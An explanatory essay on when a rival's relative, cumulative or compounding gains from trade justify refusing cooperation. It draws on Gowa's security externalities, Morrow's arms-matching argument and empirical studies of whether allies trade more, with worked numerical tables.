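# Cumulative gains and security externalities in cooperation with rivals: how to judge them

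## What it means for a gain to be relative, cumulative or compounding

A state may refuse trade, a technology sale or joint research with a rival even when both would profit, because the rival could turn its new wealth or knowledge into military power. Debate among international relations scholars over when such a refusal makes sense was most intense in the late 1980s and the 1990s, and the question has returned with the trade war between the United States and China. Much of the difficulty comes from using "relative", "cumulative" and "compounding" as if they meant roughly the same thing, because the case for refusing a deal depends heavily on which of them describes the rival's gain.

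### Absolute and relative gains

Suppose an official must approve or refuse an exchange with a rival state. The exchange would bring the home state $10 billion and the rival $20 billion. These are absolute gains, meaning what each party gets from cooperation compared with having no deal. A relative gain is the amount by which one party's gain exceeds the other's, so the rival's relative gain is $10 billion. An official who counts only absolute gains will approve the exchange, while one who counts only relative gains will refuse it.

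How much a relative gain matters depends on how large the two economies were to begin with. Suppose a deal adds 10 to the home state's economy and 20 to its rival's. If both economies start at 100, the rival ends up 9% larger. If both start at 1,000, it ends up 1% larger. If the home state starts at 300 and the rival at 100, the home state remains far ahead, though its economy goes from 3 times the size of the rival's to about 2.6 times.

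A state can have reason to prefer nothing to 10 if its partner would gain more. The partner may later use its new wealth to threaten the state, which would have nobody to appeal to. Political scientists call this lack of any authority above states anarchy, which in this sense does not mean disorder. Within a country, the same preference would usually be perverse. A shopkeeper has little to fear from a supplier who profits more from a sale, because courts and police stop the supplier from using the extra money to seize the shop.

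Realists build on this point. Kenneth Waltz, a realist quoted in Yeung and Quek's *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, wrote that "relative gain is more important than absolute gain". The opposing school, neoliberal institutionalism, accepts that anarchy makes cooperation harder but holds that international institutions can help states cooperate anyway. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that institutionalists had misread the realist analysis and so misunderstood how anarchy makes states unwilling to cooperate. An institution that catches cheats does not prevent a partner from gaining more while keeping every promise.

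Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a simple game-theoretic model to argue that the disagreement need not come from some governments caring about rank and others about prosperity. In the model, states become more or less concerned with relative gains as the constraints on them change, while their preferences stay the same. Many of the differences between the two schools then appear as special cases. This helps decision-makers because they can weigh evidence on both sides of whether a rival could actually use 20 billion dollars to coerce its neighbour, while argument cannot settle how much a government ought to mind being second.

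Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that the pursuit of relative gains impedes cooperation between two actors, but much less among more than two. With a third country added to the official's two, a home state that accepts falls 10 behind the rival but moves 10 ahead of the third country. If it refuses, it avoids falling behind the rival but gives up its gain over the third country. Even with two actors, Snidal's result depends on the game they were already in. Concern for relative gains can help turn a situation into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. But Snidal found that seeking relative gains has far smaller consequences where the absolute gains do not already form such a dilemma.

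Ordinary people also respond to relative gains, though not consistently. Yeung and Quek ran a survey experiment on Americans during the trade war. Some respondents read about a plan to remove import limits, which would benefit both countries. Their support fell by 0.71 on a seven-point scale when they also learned that Chinese citizens would gain more than Americans. When the other country was unnamed, support fell by 0.29, which might be due to chance. Other respondents read about a plan to impose import limits, which would help Americans and hurt the trading partner. Their support fell by 0.57 when they learned that the Chinese would lose more than Americans gained, although people who cared only about relative gains should have liked the plan better. Many explained that they did not want to harm people abroad.

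An earlier experiment by Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro, which Yeung and Quek review, is closer to the security worry because it varied the partner's wealth and whether the partner was an ally or an enemy. Respondents most favoured trade restrictions when the United States lost ground to a rich and hostile partner. An official can use this result to predict which deals will be hard to defend in public, but not as evidence that the rival's gain of 20 is dangerous.

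### Four meanings of "cumulative"

Suppose the official does worry about the relative gain, and a colleague warns that such gains are "cumulative". The colleague could mean any of four things.

In the mildest case, the gap stays open once it has opened. A one-off gain raises a party's level of wealth or capability once and leaves its growth rate unchanged. Say two economies are equal at 100 and a deal lifts the rival to 105. If both then grow at 2% a year, after 30 years they stand at 181 and 190. The rival is still 5% larger because both economies have grown by the same proportion. The difference in money has also grown by that proportion, from 5 to 9, so someone who follows only that figure will wrongly believe the rival is pulling away.

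The colleague might instead be thinking of many deals. If the official's ministry approves an exchange every five years, and each one leaves the rival another 5% ahead, six of them produce a lead of 34% (1.05^6 ≈ 1.34). The total is large even though no single deal looks alarming, which is a fair reason to judge the policy of approving deals as a whole. But the home state can stop approving them. If it stops after two deals, the lead stays at about 10%.

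A compounding gain raises the growth rate of wealth or capability, so the gap it opens keeps widening. Suppose two states have economies of equal size, and a deal gives the rival a technique that lifts its growth from 2% a year to 3%, while the home state continues at 2%. After *t* years the rival's economy is (1.03 / 1.02)^*t* times the size of the home state's. It is about 1% larger after the first year. After 30 years, the rival's economy has grown to 2.43 times its original size and the home state's to 1.81 times, so the rival's is 34% larger.

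This one deal produces the same 34% as the six separate deals did. The table gives the rival's lead in each case. The repeated deals take effect at the end of the fifth and tenth years and then end.

| Years from the start | One gain of 5% | Two gains of 5%, then no more deals | Growth of 3% against 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 30 | 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 50 | 5% | 10% | 63% |

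At five years, the three cannot be told apart by the size of the lead. An official who finds the rival 10% ahead after a decade of trade cannot tell from that figure alone whether the gap will stay at 10% or grow to 63%. That depends on how the deal affected the rival's growth and whether the effect continues. If the technique spreads to the home state after ten years and its growth also rises to 3%, the lead stays at 10%.

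The fourth meaning, which doesn't involve growth rates, comes from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. His *Causes of War* calls a resource cumulative if having it helps a holder protect or acquire other resources. He adapted the idea from Robert Dahl's work on inequality within societies. In a traditional farming society, a landowner can gain political power by threatening to evict the labourers who work the land, then use that power to keep the land or get more. A secret ballot weakens the link because the landowner can no longer see how the labourers vote. Van Evera applies the same reasoning to states. When one conquest makes the next easier, governments have to fight harder over each.

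Fearon (1996) formalized the same idea in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. In the model, two states bargain over territory in successive periods, and the division in one period determines their odds of winning a war in the next. A state that gives up territory therefore also loses some of its ability to resist the next demand.

A gain can be cumulative in Van Evera's sense without compounding, or compound without being cumulative. In the age of steam, a coaling station helped a navy hold distant possessions but did almost nothing for economic growth at home. A better way of training engineers may raise growth for decades without helping anyone seize territory, at least until the extra wealth pays for an army. An industrial region can add to both growth and military power. Van Evera was also writing about resources that a conqueror can take, and he judged that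 states have usually overstated how cumulative these are. His theory therefore applies to a voluntary exchange only through what the recipient can later do with what it receives, and calling the gains from a trade deal "cumulative" does not by itself make his argument apply to them.

### When a rival's gain justifies refusal

The official cannot decide from any of the four meanings alone, because a rival's relative gain can be large and growing without ever threatening anybody. The gain justifies refusing a profitable exchange only if five conditions hold. The sections below take these conditions in turn and then apply them to artificial intelligence, where AI systems that speed up AI research might cause a small lead to grow.

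1. *The gain becomes usable power.* If the rival's citizens spend the 20 on holidays, the home state is no less safe. If the rival's government can tax it to build missiles, or if the deal transfers something of direct military use, the exchange has what Joanne Gowa called a security externality: an effect on military security that the traders' prices leave out.

2. *The harm outweighs the home state's own gain.* The home state can buy missiles as well, with its 10. If refusal would deny the rival the full 20, then refusing pays only when each unit in the rival's hands does the home state more than half a unit of harm.

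3. *The gain lasts or grows.* An advantage that disappears before the rival can turn it into military strength does no damage. A lasting gain need not compound to be dangerous, since a steady 5% could be enough where the military balance is very close. A compounding gain, or a resource that helps its owner to take others, can become dangerous from a much smaller start.

4. *The response would come too late.* A 34% gap that takes 30 years to open also gives the home state 30 years in which to rearm, find allies, copy the technique or stop trading. What counts is how quickly the rival can convert its gain into usable strength, compared with how quickly the home state can notice and answer.

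5. *Refusing really denies the rival the gain.* If another country will sell the rival the same thing on the same terms, the official gives up 10 and prevents nothing.

The conditions affect one another. Suppose that after a refusal the rival could still get 15 of its 20 elsewhere. The official would then be giving up 10 to deny the rival 5, and each of those 5 units would have to do more than two units of harm for refusal to be worthwhile. That threshold is four times as high as before, even though the rival's military plans have not changed. Most of the alarm tends to be about those plans, but an official who studies only them can get the first four conditions right and still reach the wrong decision.

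Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, doubted that the last condition holds in a world of several great powers. He argued that shifting alliances make it unlikely that a state in such a world can improve its security by cutting back economic cooperation. He added that economic conflict can itself make a potential threat worse, an effect the sums above leave out. Liberman was writing about the years after the Cold War. It is less clear how far his argument applies when two states are much more powerful than the rest, and Snidal's result for two actors gives some reason to expect that it applies less well.

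A case for refusal can be weaker than it sounds, because all five conditions must hold together. If each has an independent 80% chance of being true, all five are true about a third of the time. They are probably not independent, since a rival that quickly turns wealth into weapons may also leave less time to respond. But a one-in-three chance is not a reason to approve, because if the final loss is a lost war, even a much smaller chance of it could mean an expected loss of more than 10.

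## Trace how gains from trade become military power

In 1989 the political scientist Joanne Gowa argued that trade can strengthen a rival's army even when the goods are harmless, such as wheat. If she is right, an official who checks the cargo only for dangerous goods, such as missile parts, will miss much of how the rival's $20 billion could turn into military strength.

### How trade in grain can pay for artillery

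Suppose the rival has 100 workers, and 60 of them grow the grain its people eat. It has poor soil but good textile mills, and the home state has the opposite. Once trade opens, 40 weavers can earn enough from selling cloth abroad to buy all the grain that the 60 farmers used to grow. The rival's people eat as well as before, and 20 workers are free to build houses or make artillery shells.

Those 20 workers are both the gain from trade and the military danger, which is Gowa's central point. Trade raises income because it lets a country use its resources more efficiently, and greater efficiency frees resources that a government can put into arms. The rival therefore cannot have the extra income without also having the means to arm, even if the two countries trade only civilian goods such as cloth and grain.

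Merchants have no reason to care whether a sale of grain helps a rival make shells, because their profit is the same either way. This danger, which the price of the grain does not reflect, is the security externality. Left to themselves, merchants will trade more with enemies and less with allies than is good for their country's safety, which gives governments a reason to step in.

A rival may spend its gains from trade on civilian goods such as housing. Gowa's argument concerns only what trade makes possible, not how much of the gain a state spends on arms.

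### What the tariff game leaves out

When Gowa wrote, scholars usually explained trade barriers as a prisoner's dilemma over tariffs. A country that buys a large share of the world's coffee can push the price down by taxing imports, since foreign growers have to charge less to keep selling there. A large country can therefore profit from a tariff as long as its partner doesn't retaliate. Each of two such states most wants to keep its own tariff while the other opens its market. Free trade on both sides comes second, tariffs on both sides third, and opening its market to a partner that stays closed last. Each state does better with a tariff whatever the other does, so both end up with tariffs.

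Two states that trade year after year can escape this trap if each keeps its market open only as long as the other does. On this account, the main obstacle to free trade is the temptation to cheat. Gowa objected that the payoffs measure only income, so they would be the same for the United States whether its partner was Canada or the Soviet Union.

The table uses invented figures to show how the effect of trade on the home state depends on its partner. The first column gives the home state's income in an ordinary tariff game. In the second, the partner is an adversary, and each unit of its income harms the home state by half a unit. In the third, the partner is an ally, and each unit of its income benefits the home state by a fifth of a unit.

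| Outcome | Income alone | Partner is an adversary | Partner is an ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home closed, partner open | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both open | 3 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Both closed | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Home open, partner closed | 0 | −2.5 | 1 |
| Patience needed to keep both open | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The last row depends on how much a state values next year's payoff relative to this year's. This ratio, *δ*, lies between 0 and 1. Keeping the bargain brings *R*, the payoff when both markets are open, every year. Cheating brings the higher payoff *T* once and then *P* every year after, because the partner closes its market for good. The bargain holds if *δ* is at least (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*). For income alone, that is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.50. Two adversaries need 0.78 and two allies only 0.37, although the incomes are identical in all three cases. If each unit of an adversary's income did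 one unit of harm to the home state, free trade would be worth no more to that state than closed markets, and no amount of patience would sustain the bargain.

*Alliance Networks and Trade* (Haim 2015) describes a repeated tariff game of this kind that Gowa and Edward Mansfield used in 1993. In their game, the cooperative outcome is harder to sustain when the trading partner is an enemy and easier when it is an ally.

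### Two remedies that adversaries might try

Gowa considered two ways adversaries might keep trading while removing the danger, and expected both to fail.

The two states could open trade first, then each spend part of its new income to restore the old military balance. Suppose the home state gains 10 and the rival 20, as in the official's example, and the rival spends 2 on missiles. If the home state can offset them by spending 2, it keeps 8 and is still better off for trading. If the rival spends 10, the home state must spend its entire gain to match it, while the rival still has 10 left. The home state would then have to pay for any further arming from what it earned before trade began. Gowa's pessimism seems right for a determined rival that gains more from the deal, but too sweeping for one that spends little on arms.

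States could also negotiate over trade and arms together, so that a rival gets grain only if it keeps its army below an agreed size. But under anarchy nobody can enforce that limit. Cheating on arms is also easier to hide than cheating on trade. Exporters notice a new tariff the day they have to pay it, whereas a government can conceal a weapons programme for years. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and forbade Germany an air force. During the 1920s Germany secretly trained pilots in the Soviet Union, and in 1935 Hitler openly repudiated the limits.

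Gowa's example of the difficulty was France between the wars. The Treaty of Versailles obliged Germany to pay reparations, and France badly wanted the money. To earn the foreign currency to pay, Germany had to export more than it imported, which meant returning its coal, steel and chemical industries to full production. Those industries could also equip an army. In 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, to collect coal directly, and many German workers responded by refusing to work. Reparations are not trade, but the French government faced much the same choice as a trade official, because the industrial recovery that would have let Germany pay would also have made it dangerous again.

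### Why an ally's gain is different

If the 20 freed workers make shells for an army that will fight on the home state's side, the home state shares the benefit without paying for it. The security externality is then positive, and the home state has a reason to lower its trade barriers. Gowa concluded that free trade is more likely within alliances than across them.

She expected this to hold more strongly in bipolar systems than in multipolar ones, partly because allies have fewer chances to defect. Where there are several great powers, a dissatisfied ally can join another camp. Italy had been allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary for more than 30 years when it went to war against Austria-Hungary in 1915, and any strength it had gained from trade with its old partners was then used against them. During the Cold War, the only other great power an ally of the United States could turn to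 was the Soviet Union, which most allies had joined the alliance to resist. Defection was therefore rarer, although China did break with the Soviet Union.

Even a fairly small risk of exit matters a good deal. In the table, a unit of income is worth +0.2 to the home state when an ally has it and −0.5 when an adversary does. If *q* is the chance that today's ally stays an ally, the expected value of each unit is 0.2*q* − 0.5(1 − *q*), which is negative when *q* is below about 71%. The home state could therefore have a security reason to restrict trade even with a country that will probably remain its ally.

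A great power that expects to keep its allies also has more reason to invest in them. It can give up tariff income today because the stronger ally will still be on its side in 20 years. After the Second World War, the United States helped set up the European Economic Community, even though a customs union put American exporters at a disadvantage in Europe. Haim explains this as an attempt to turn European prosperity into strength for the Western side. The Soviet Union responded by promoting trade among its own allies through their economic organization, Comecon.

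Gowa made claims about likelihood and did not hold that a bipolar alliance must open its markets. A tariff still brings a large country income at its ally's expense. Bipolarity can also discourage open markets, because an ally with nowhere else to go is easy to exploit and a great power that can count on its loyalty has less need to reward it. The theory alone cannot show which effect is larger.

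### Testing whether allies trade more

Gowa and Mansfield's 1993 study put both predictions to the test with data on trade between the major powers over an 80-year period beginning in 1905. They used what economists call a gravity model, which predicts more trade between two countries when their economies are large and close together. In simplified form it is

ln(trade) = *a* + *b*₁ ln(incomes) + *b*₂ ln(populations) + *b*₃ ln(distance) + *c* × alliance + other terms

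where "alliance" equals 1 for allies and 0 for everyone else. The coefficient *c* measures how much allies trade beyond what their size and distance would lead one to expect. Because trade enters as a logarithm, a coefficient of 0.5 means *e*^0.5 − 1, or about 65% more trade. Gowa and Mansfield found that alliances had a large and statistically significant effect, and that it was stronger in bipolar than in multipolar systems.

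The evidence for the second finding is thin because all the bipolar years come from the Cold War. The major powers allied with the United States were then also market economies and mostly democracies, while their adversary centrally planned its economy and foreign trade. The allies might have traded mainly with one another even if nobody had worried about security externalities.

Morrow, Siverson and Tabares (1998) tested this possibility in *The Political Determinants of International Trade*, using a gravity model of trade between major powers from 1907 to 1990. Countries traded more with each other when both were democracies and when they had similar interests. Alliances did not consistently increase trade, even when the model distinguished bipolar from multipolar systems.

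Both sides' numbers were challenged. Attempts to replicate the 1998 study led Morrow, Siverson and Tabares (1999) to report, in *Correction to “The Political Determinants of International Trade”*, that their computer program had produced wrong coefficients and standard errors. They published new tables and described their revised interpretation as "slightly modified". According to Haim, Gowa and Mansfield later argued that coding errors had affected the results.

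Even if the code were correct, a measurement problem would remain. Morrow and colleagues measured how similar two states' interests were by comparing the sets of alliances each had signed. Allies often have similar sets, so this measure already contains much of the information about alliances. If a model includes both variables, a weak estimated effect of alliances could mean that alliances do nothing, or that the measure of interests has captured their effect.

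Their result also weakens the case for Gowa's mechanism less than it first seems to. A state has little to fear from a partner with the same interests, whether or not the two have signed a treaty. If shared interests raise trade and treaties add nothing, governments may still be responding to security externalities, and a treaty may be only a rough sign of which partners are safe. If so, the rival's intentions deserve more of the official's attention than the treaties it has signed.

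#### Which promise the allies made

Members of a defence pact promise to fight if someone attacks one of them, while members of other alliances promise only neutrality, non-aggression or consultation. In *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, Long (2003) reasoned that a partner's added strength benefits a state only if the partner has promised to use it in that state's defence. Using two sources of alliance data on the major powers from 1885 to 1990, he found that members of defence pacts traded more with each other. Trade between members of the weaker kinds of alliance was statistically indistinguishable from trade between countries with no alliance.

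This partly explains the earlier disagreement, because a study that treats all alliances alike averages those that have an effect with those that have none. The non-aggression pact that Germany and the Soviet Union signed in August 1939 illustrates the logic. Soviet oil and grain made Germany stronger, Germany had not promised to use that strength to defend anyone, and it invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Trade between the two countries grew under the pact, so Long's finding holds on average but not in every case.

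#### The allies of allies

Haim looked beyond pairs of countries. Cuba, for example, was too small to threaten the United States on its own, however much of its trade income it spent on weapons. American officials worried about its gains because it was a partner of the Soviet Union. Cuba could also have passed on goods that the United States would not sell to Moscow directly.

For each pair of countries between 1948 and 2006, Haim counted the allies they shared and subtracted the allies that only one of them had. He first used newer data to reproduce the 1993 finding that allies trade more. When he added his count to the analysis, the effect of a direct alliance fell to little more than a third of its size. A direct alliance was then associated with as much extra trade as 25 additional shared alliances. That number fell to about 14 when he controlled for borders, trade agreements, currency,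 language and colonial history. It fell to about 4 when he also controlled for joint democracy and similarity of votes at the United Nations, and the direct alliance effect was no longer statistically significant.

Haim also used an algorithm to sort countries into groups with dense alliance ties among their members. In the fullest version of this model, being in the same group predicted nearly four times as much extra trade as a direct alliance did, although direct alliances still had a significant effect in this model. His use of United Nations votes avoids the overlap problem in the 1998 study. But he counted non-aggression treaties and looser understandings together with defence pacts, which on Long's evidence would make the effect of direct alliances on trade look smaller than it is.

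An official judging a sale may need to worry more about the buyer's allies than about the buyer. If the rival in the example has no quarrel with the home state but belongs to a hostile bloc, some of its 20 may strengthen the bloc's other members.

#### An awkward result from the interwar years

Gowa and Hicks (2013), in *Politics, Institutions, and Trade*, studied the interwar period, which was also the source of Gowa's French example. Using about 35,000 observations on the trade of 54 nations between 1919 and 1938, they found that military alliances reduced trade between their signatories. Because the interwar years were multipolar, Gowa's argument would suggest a weak effect, but not a negative one. Perhaps states in that period allied with countries they needed for protection rather than with those that had something to sell them. The result is a reason not to assume that alliances increase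 trade in a world with several great powers.

### Newer evidence from NATO, and what happens when allies may leave

Countries joined NATO at different times, so researchers can compare the same pair of countries before and after they became allies, which accounts for some permanent differences between pairs, such as distance and language. Li, Ge and Lin (2024) studied the three eastward expansions after the Cold War, using trade data from 1995 to 2015, and found that joining raised trade between old and new members in both directions. Trade in security-sensitive products also rose. *Beyond security* (Jackson, Luck and Shepotylo, 2026) estimates from data for 1948 to 2022 that joining NATO raises exports between members by 12% to 27%. It also finds that after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, members traded about 9% to 15% more with each other, compared with pairs outside NATO.

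Neri-Lainé (2026), in *Sovereign Gravity*, found a much larger average increase in trade, 66%, for military alliances in general, though it varied widely by type of alliance and size of partner. Yet Kapstein and Sayad (2026), in *Military Allies and International Trade*, found that NATO members overall do not trade more with one another than with other countries, including adversaries, although joining was associated with more trade between new and old members.

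The last two findings are compatible because they answer different questions. Suppose Poland traded much less with Germany in the early 1990s than its size and location would suggest, because it had spent decades in the Soviet bloc. If that trade doubles after Poland joins NATO, the effect of joining looks large, even though Poland and Germany may still trade no more than two comparable countries outside NATO. Much of the rise after accession could be recovery from the Cold War. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999 and the European Union in 2004, and were rebuilding their economies throughout.

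The timing of the trade gains does not fully resolve this doubt. Luck, Jackson and Shepotylo report in *NATO’S Hidden Dividend and the Avoidable Cost of U.S. Withdrawal* that trade starts to rise about three years before a country formally joins NATO. They attribute this to candidates aligning their institutions and standards in advance, but the same pattern would appear if domestic reform caused both the trade and the invitation to join. Their estimates account for EU membership, trade agreements and other defence pacts, so the EU alone is unlikely to explain the effect.

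According to Luck and colleagues, the gains build up over five to ten years and often pass 65% after 15 to 20. A country that doubts its alliance will last 15 years has less reason to make the investments that produce them. In 2025 Denmark chose a French-Italian air defence system over the American Patriot. Slow American deliveries were part of the reason, but the chairman of the Danish parliament's defence committee, Rasmus Jarlov, had also said that buying American weapons was "a security risk that we cannot run". Gowa's discussion of exit mostly concerns a great power that worries about losing its allies, but in this case a small ally was worried about losing the great power.

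Luck and colleagues also modelled what would happen if the United States left NATO. American exports would fall by 16.1%, about $240 billion a year, and national output by 0.41%, about $100 billion. (Their list of key findings gives the fall in output as 4%, apparently a slip, since $100 billion is well under 1% of American output.) A country loses much less income than trade because workers who lose export jobs usually find other work. This matters for Gowa's argument because governments turn income into arms, so an official who measures the danger by the value of a rival's imports will overstate it.

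### Other reasons why allies might trade

These tests measure whether allies trade more with each other. None of them includes direct evidence of a government restricting trade because it fears what its partner will do with the freed resources, and at least two other explanations would fit the same trade pattern.

Companies may trade more with allied countries because they run less risk of losing their property to violence. Neri-Lainé's model explains the trade this way, without assuming that governments worry about a partner's army. Alliances also seem to protect trade from political quarrels. *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025) estimates how trade between two countries changes after their relations shift, and among NATO pairs the response was statistically indistinguishable from zero. That could mean that governments don't restrict trade with allies they are annoyed with, or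 that firms keep trading because they expect the quarrel to pass.

Causation may also run the other way, from trade to alliances. *Trade and Asymmetric Alliances* examines why great powers ally with weak countries that add little to their security and may drag them into wars. It presents evidence that trade makes such alliances more likely to form and less likely to dissolve, because great powers want to protect valuable commerce.

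One way to tell the explanations apart is to look at which goods alliances affect. Jackson and colleagues found the NATO effect concentrated in intermediate goods, differentiated goods (those that vary from one producer to another) and dual-use goods, which have both military and civilian applications. Gowa and Mansfield (2004), in *Alliances, Imperfect Markets, and Major-Power Trade*, found that alliances more strongly influence trade in goods produced under increasing returns to scale, where a larger factory makes each unit more cheaply. These effects are narrower than we would expect if governments feared freed resources in general. Alliances should then affect trade in almost everything, since importing grain frees workers just as well as importing machine tools does.

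Gowa and Mansfield explain this without appealing to fear of the partner's army. A firm that builds a huge factory to serve a foreign market depends on that country's government, which can promise low tariffs before the factory is built and raise them afterwards. Firms that foresee this will build too little. An alliance makes the promise easier to believe because both governments have other reasons to stay on good terms. The pattern across goods fits direct military use and the protection of long-term investments better than it fits Gowa's broad argument of 1989. Trade does free up resources, so her mechanism is sound economics, but it is less clear that governments usually act on it when the goods have no military use.

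### What to check first

An assessor should begin with the goods, but needs more than a list of who buys them. Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, found that most dual-use goods are intermediate inputs such as machine tools and chemicals. The same kind of computer-controlled machine, for example, makes parts for Russian Iskander missiles and for golf clubs. So they traced how much of each good reaches the military through the whole supply chain, and adjusted for how easily buyers could find a substitute. The resulting measure explains 85% of the variation in which goods appear on official dual-use lists, while the share of sales made directly to the military explains 35%. This shows that the measure captures what security agencies already worry about, but not whether they worry about the right things.

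Alekseev and Lin illustrate the calculation with American chips. Of each dollar of chips exported to China, roughly 20 cents' worth ends up with the Chinese military, and roughly 10 cents' worth comes back to American buyers inside electronics. An export tax raises the price of both. Let *w* be the importance of the military contest relative to consumption at home. Leaving aside the ordinary commercial motives, there is a case for a tax when 0.20*w* is larger than 0.10, which means when *w* is above one half. If China can easily replace American chips with its own, the best tax is smaller.

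The next step is to estimate the resources that the exchange frees. Suppose the rival buys machine tools for $1 billion and could have made them at home for $1.1 billion. The trade frees $0.1 billion, a tenth of the import's recorded value. If the rival could not have made the tools at any price, the sum hardly matters, because it may be unable to run a production line without them. The official needs to know what the rival would do without the import, which the invoice price does not show.

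Finally, the assessor should identify how the rival's military could use the freed workers. Twenty former farmers can dig trenches or fill shells after a little training, but they cannot design a radar. If the rival's shell factories are short of workers, the grain trade helps them directly. If the factories have enough workers but too little nitrate for explosives, the freed farmers add almost nothing, and one shipload of nitrates could do more for the rival's army than a year of grain.

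## Compare each side's gain and how much of it goes to arms

Trade may free resources for a rival's army, but the home state also gains from trade and can spend some of that gain on its own military in response. Morrow (1997), in *When Do “Relative Gains” Impede Trade?*, argued that the case against trading with rivals ignores this. If a state does not have to spend its entire gain on its military, it is better off with trade than without, even when its rival gains more. To check whether this holds for a particular deal, the official needs to know how much each side gains and what share of the rival's gain will go to arms.

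### The cost of matching the rival

In the official's example, the home state gains 10 and the rival gains 20. If the rival spends a share *s* of its gain on new arms, it buys 20*s* worth. If the home state matches that spending one for one, it keeps 10 − 20*s* of its own gain, which is 9 when *s* is 5%. Trade leaves the home state better off as long as *s* is below one half.

Some weapons cost more to counter than to build. Sea mines are cheap, for example, while clearing them is slow and expensive. If the home state must spend 2 for every 1 the rival spends, it keeps 10 − 40*s*, which is 8 at *s* = 5% and nothing at 25%. In general, if countering one unit of the rival's arms costs *k*, trade pays as long as

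*s* < home state's gain / (*k* × rival's gain)

The table shows what the home state keeps out of its 10.

| Share of the rival's gain spent on arms (*s*) | Countering costs half as much (*k* = 0.5) | Countering costs the same (*k* = 1) | Countering costs twice as much (*k* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 9 | 8 |
| 10% | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 50% | 5 | 0 | −10 |

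Each unit of the rival's gain harms the home state by *k* × *s*, which must exceed one half for refusal to make sense. At *s* = 5% and *k* = 1, the harm is only one twentieth, so the rival would have to gain more than 20 times as much as the home state before refusal made sense. This is why Morrow thought that only a very unequal division of gains would block trade, unless states spend a large fraction of their gains on arms.

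The right value of *k* also depends on whether the home state's safety comes from the difference between the two arsenals or from their ratio. One-for-one matching preserves only the difference. According to SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets, the United States spent 2.8 times as much on its military as China in 2025. To keep that ratio, the United States would have to add $2.80 for every dollar China added. With *k* at 2.8, the official's threshold falls from 50% to about 18%.

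The rival may also respond to the home state's new arms. Collier and Hoeffler, in *Military expenditure*, used global data for 1960–99 to estimate that an initial rise in one country's military spending eventually leads to a rise more than twice as large in both that country and its neighbour. Suppose the rival answers each unit of the home state's new arms with another half unit. The rival's first unit draws one unit from the home state, the rival then adds half a unit, the home state matches it, and so on until each has spent 2. At *s* = 5% the home state then keeps 8 instead of 9, and its threshold is 25%. If the home state also has to spend 2 to counter each 1 the rival spends, the rival's first 1 draws a reply of 2, which draws another 1 from the rival, and the race continues until one side runs out of money or accepts a weaker position.

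So Morrow's argument holds for most plausible values of *s*, provided the arms race stabilizes and the home state's new weapons arrive in time.

### When a much larger country would refuse

The matching calculation takes *s* as given. Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin (2022), in *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade*, built a model in which both countries choose how much to arm and a country can rationally refuse to trade.

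The model has two periods. In the first, peace prevails and each country divides its income *Y* between consumption *C*, investment *Z* and arms *G*. In the second, peace continues with probability 1 − *q*, and each country consumes what its own investment produced. With probability *q* there is a conflict, and the output of both countries goes into a common pool. Country *i*'s share of the pool is

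*φ*ᵢ = *G*ᵢ^*m* / (*G*ᵢ^*m* + *G*ⱼ^*m*)

where *m*, between 0 and 1, measures how effective arms are. The share can represent the result of fighting, or of a bargain that reflects each side's military strength. Each country maximizes ln(consumption now) + *δ* × the expected value of ln(consumption later), where *δ* is the weight it gives to the future.

For each unit a country consumes now, it does best to spend *δqm*(1 − *φ*) on arms and *δ*(1 − *q* + *qθ*) on investment, where *θ* is its share of the two countries' combined investment. The smaller country therefore has more reason to arm and less reason to invest. Its share of power *φ* is low, so it has more left to win by arming. Its share of investment *θ* is also low, so in a conflict it would live mostly on what the larger country had invested, and its own investment would hardly matter.

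Trade enters through first-period income. Each country makes one input from its resources *R*, and combining the two inputs produces more than using either alone. Opening trade multiplies country *i*'s income by

[1 + (*R*ᵢ/*R*ⱼ)^(−(*σ* − 1)/*σ*)]^(1/(*σ* − 1))

where *σ*, which is above 1, measures how easily one input can replace the other. This multiplier is larger for the smaller country. Its own input is scarce and sells at a high price, and trade gives it access to a large supply of the input it lacks. The larger country can buy only a little of its partner's input, so its income barely changes.

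In this example, the larger country holds 95 of 100 units of resources. The table shows the model's solution for *σ* = 4, *q* = 0.9 and *m* = *δ* = 1, the values Garfinkel and colleagues used for their graph of payoffs.

| | Larger, no trade | Larger, trade | Smaller, no trade | Smaller, trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 95 | 98.4 | 5 | 10.8 |
| Arms | 7.9 | 10.8 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Arms as a share of income | 8% | 11% | 39% | 37% |
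| Consumption now | 43.7 | 44.1 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| Consumption later, if peace holds | 43.4 | 43.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Consumption later, if there is a conflict | 35.0 | 32.2 | 8.8 | 12.0 |

Trade more than doubles the smaller country's income and raises the larger country's by 3.5%. The larger country still does better by refusing to trade, because trading lets it consume 0.4 more now but leaves it with 2.8 less later if there is a conflict, and the chance of conflict is 90%.

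The larger country refuses to trade even though it could afford to match its rival's added arms one for one. With trade, the smaller country adds 2.0 to its arms, and the larger adds 2.9 of the 3.4 it gains in income. But the larger country's advantage in arms falls from 4:1 to about 2.7:1, and its share of the pool falls from 80% to 73%. Restoring the old ratio would cost about 8, more than twice what it gains from trade. Morrow's conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether security comes from the difference between the two arsenals or from their ratio.

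#### How unequal the two countries must be

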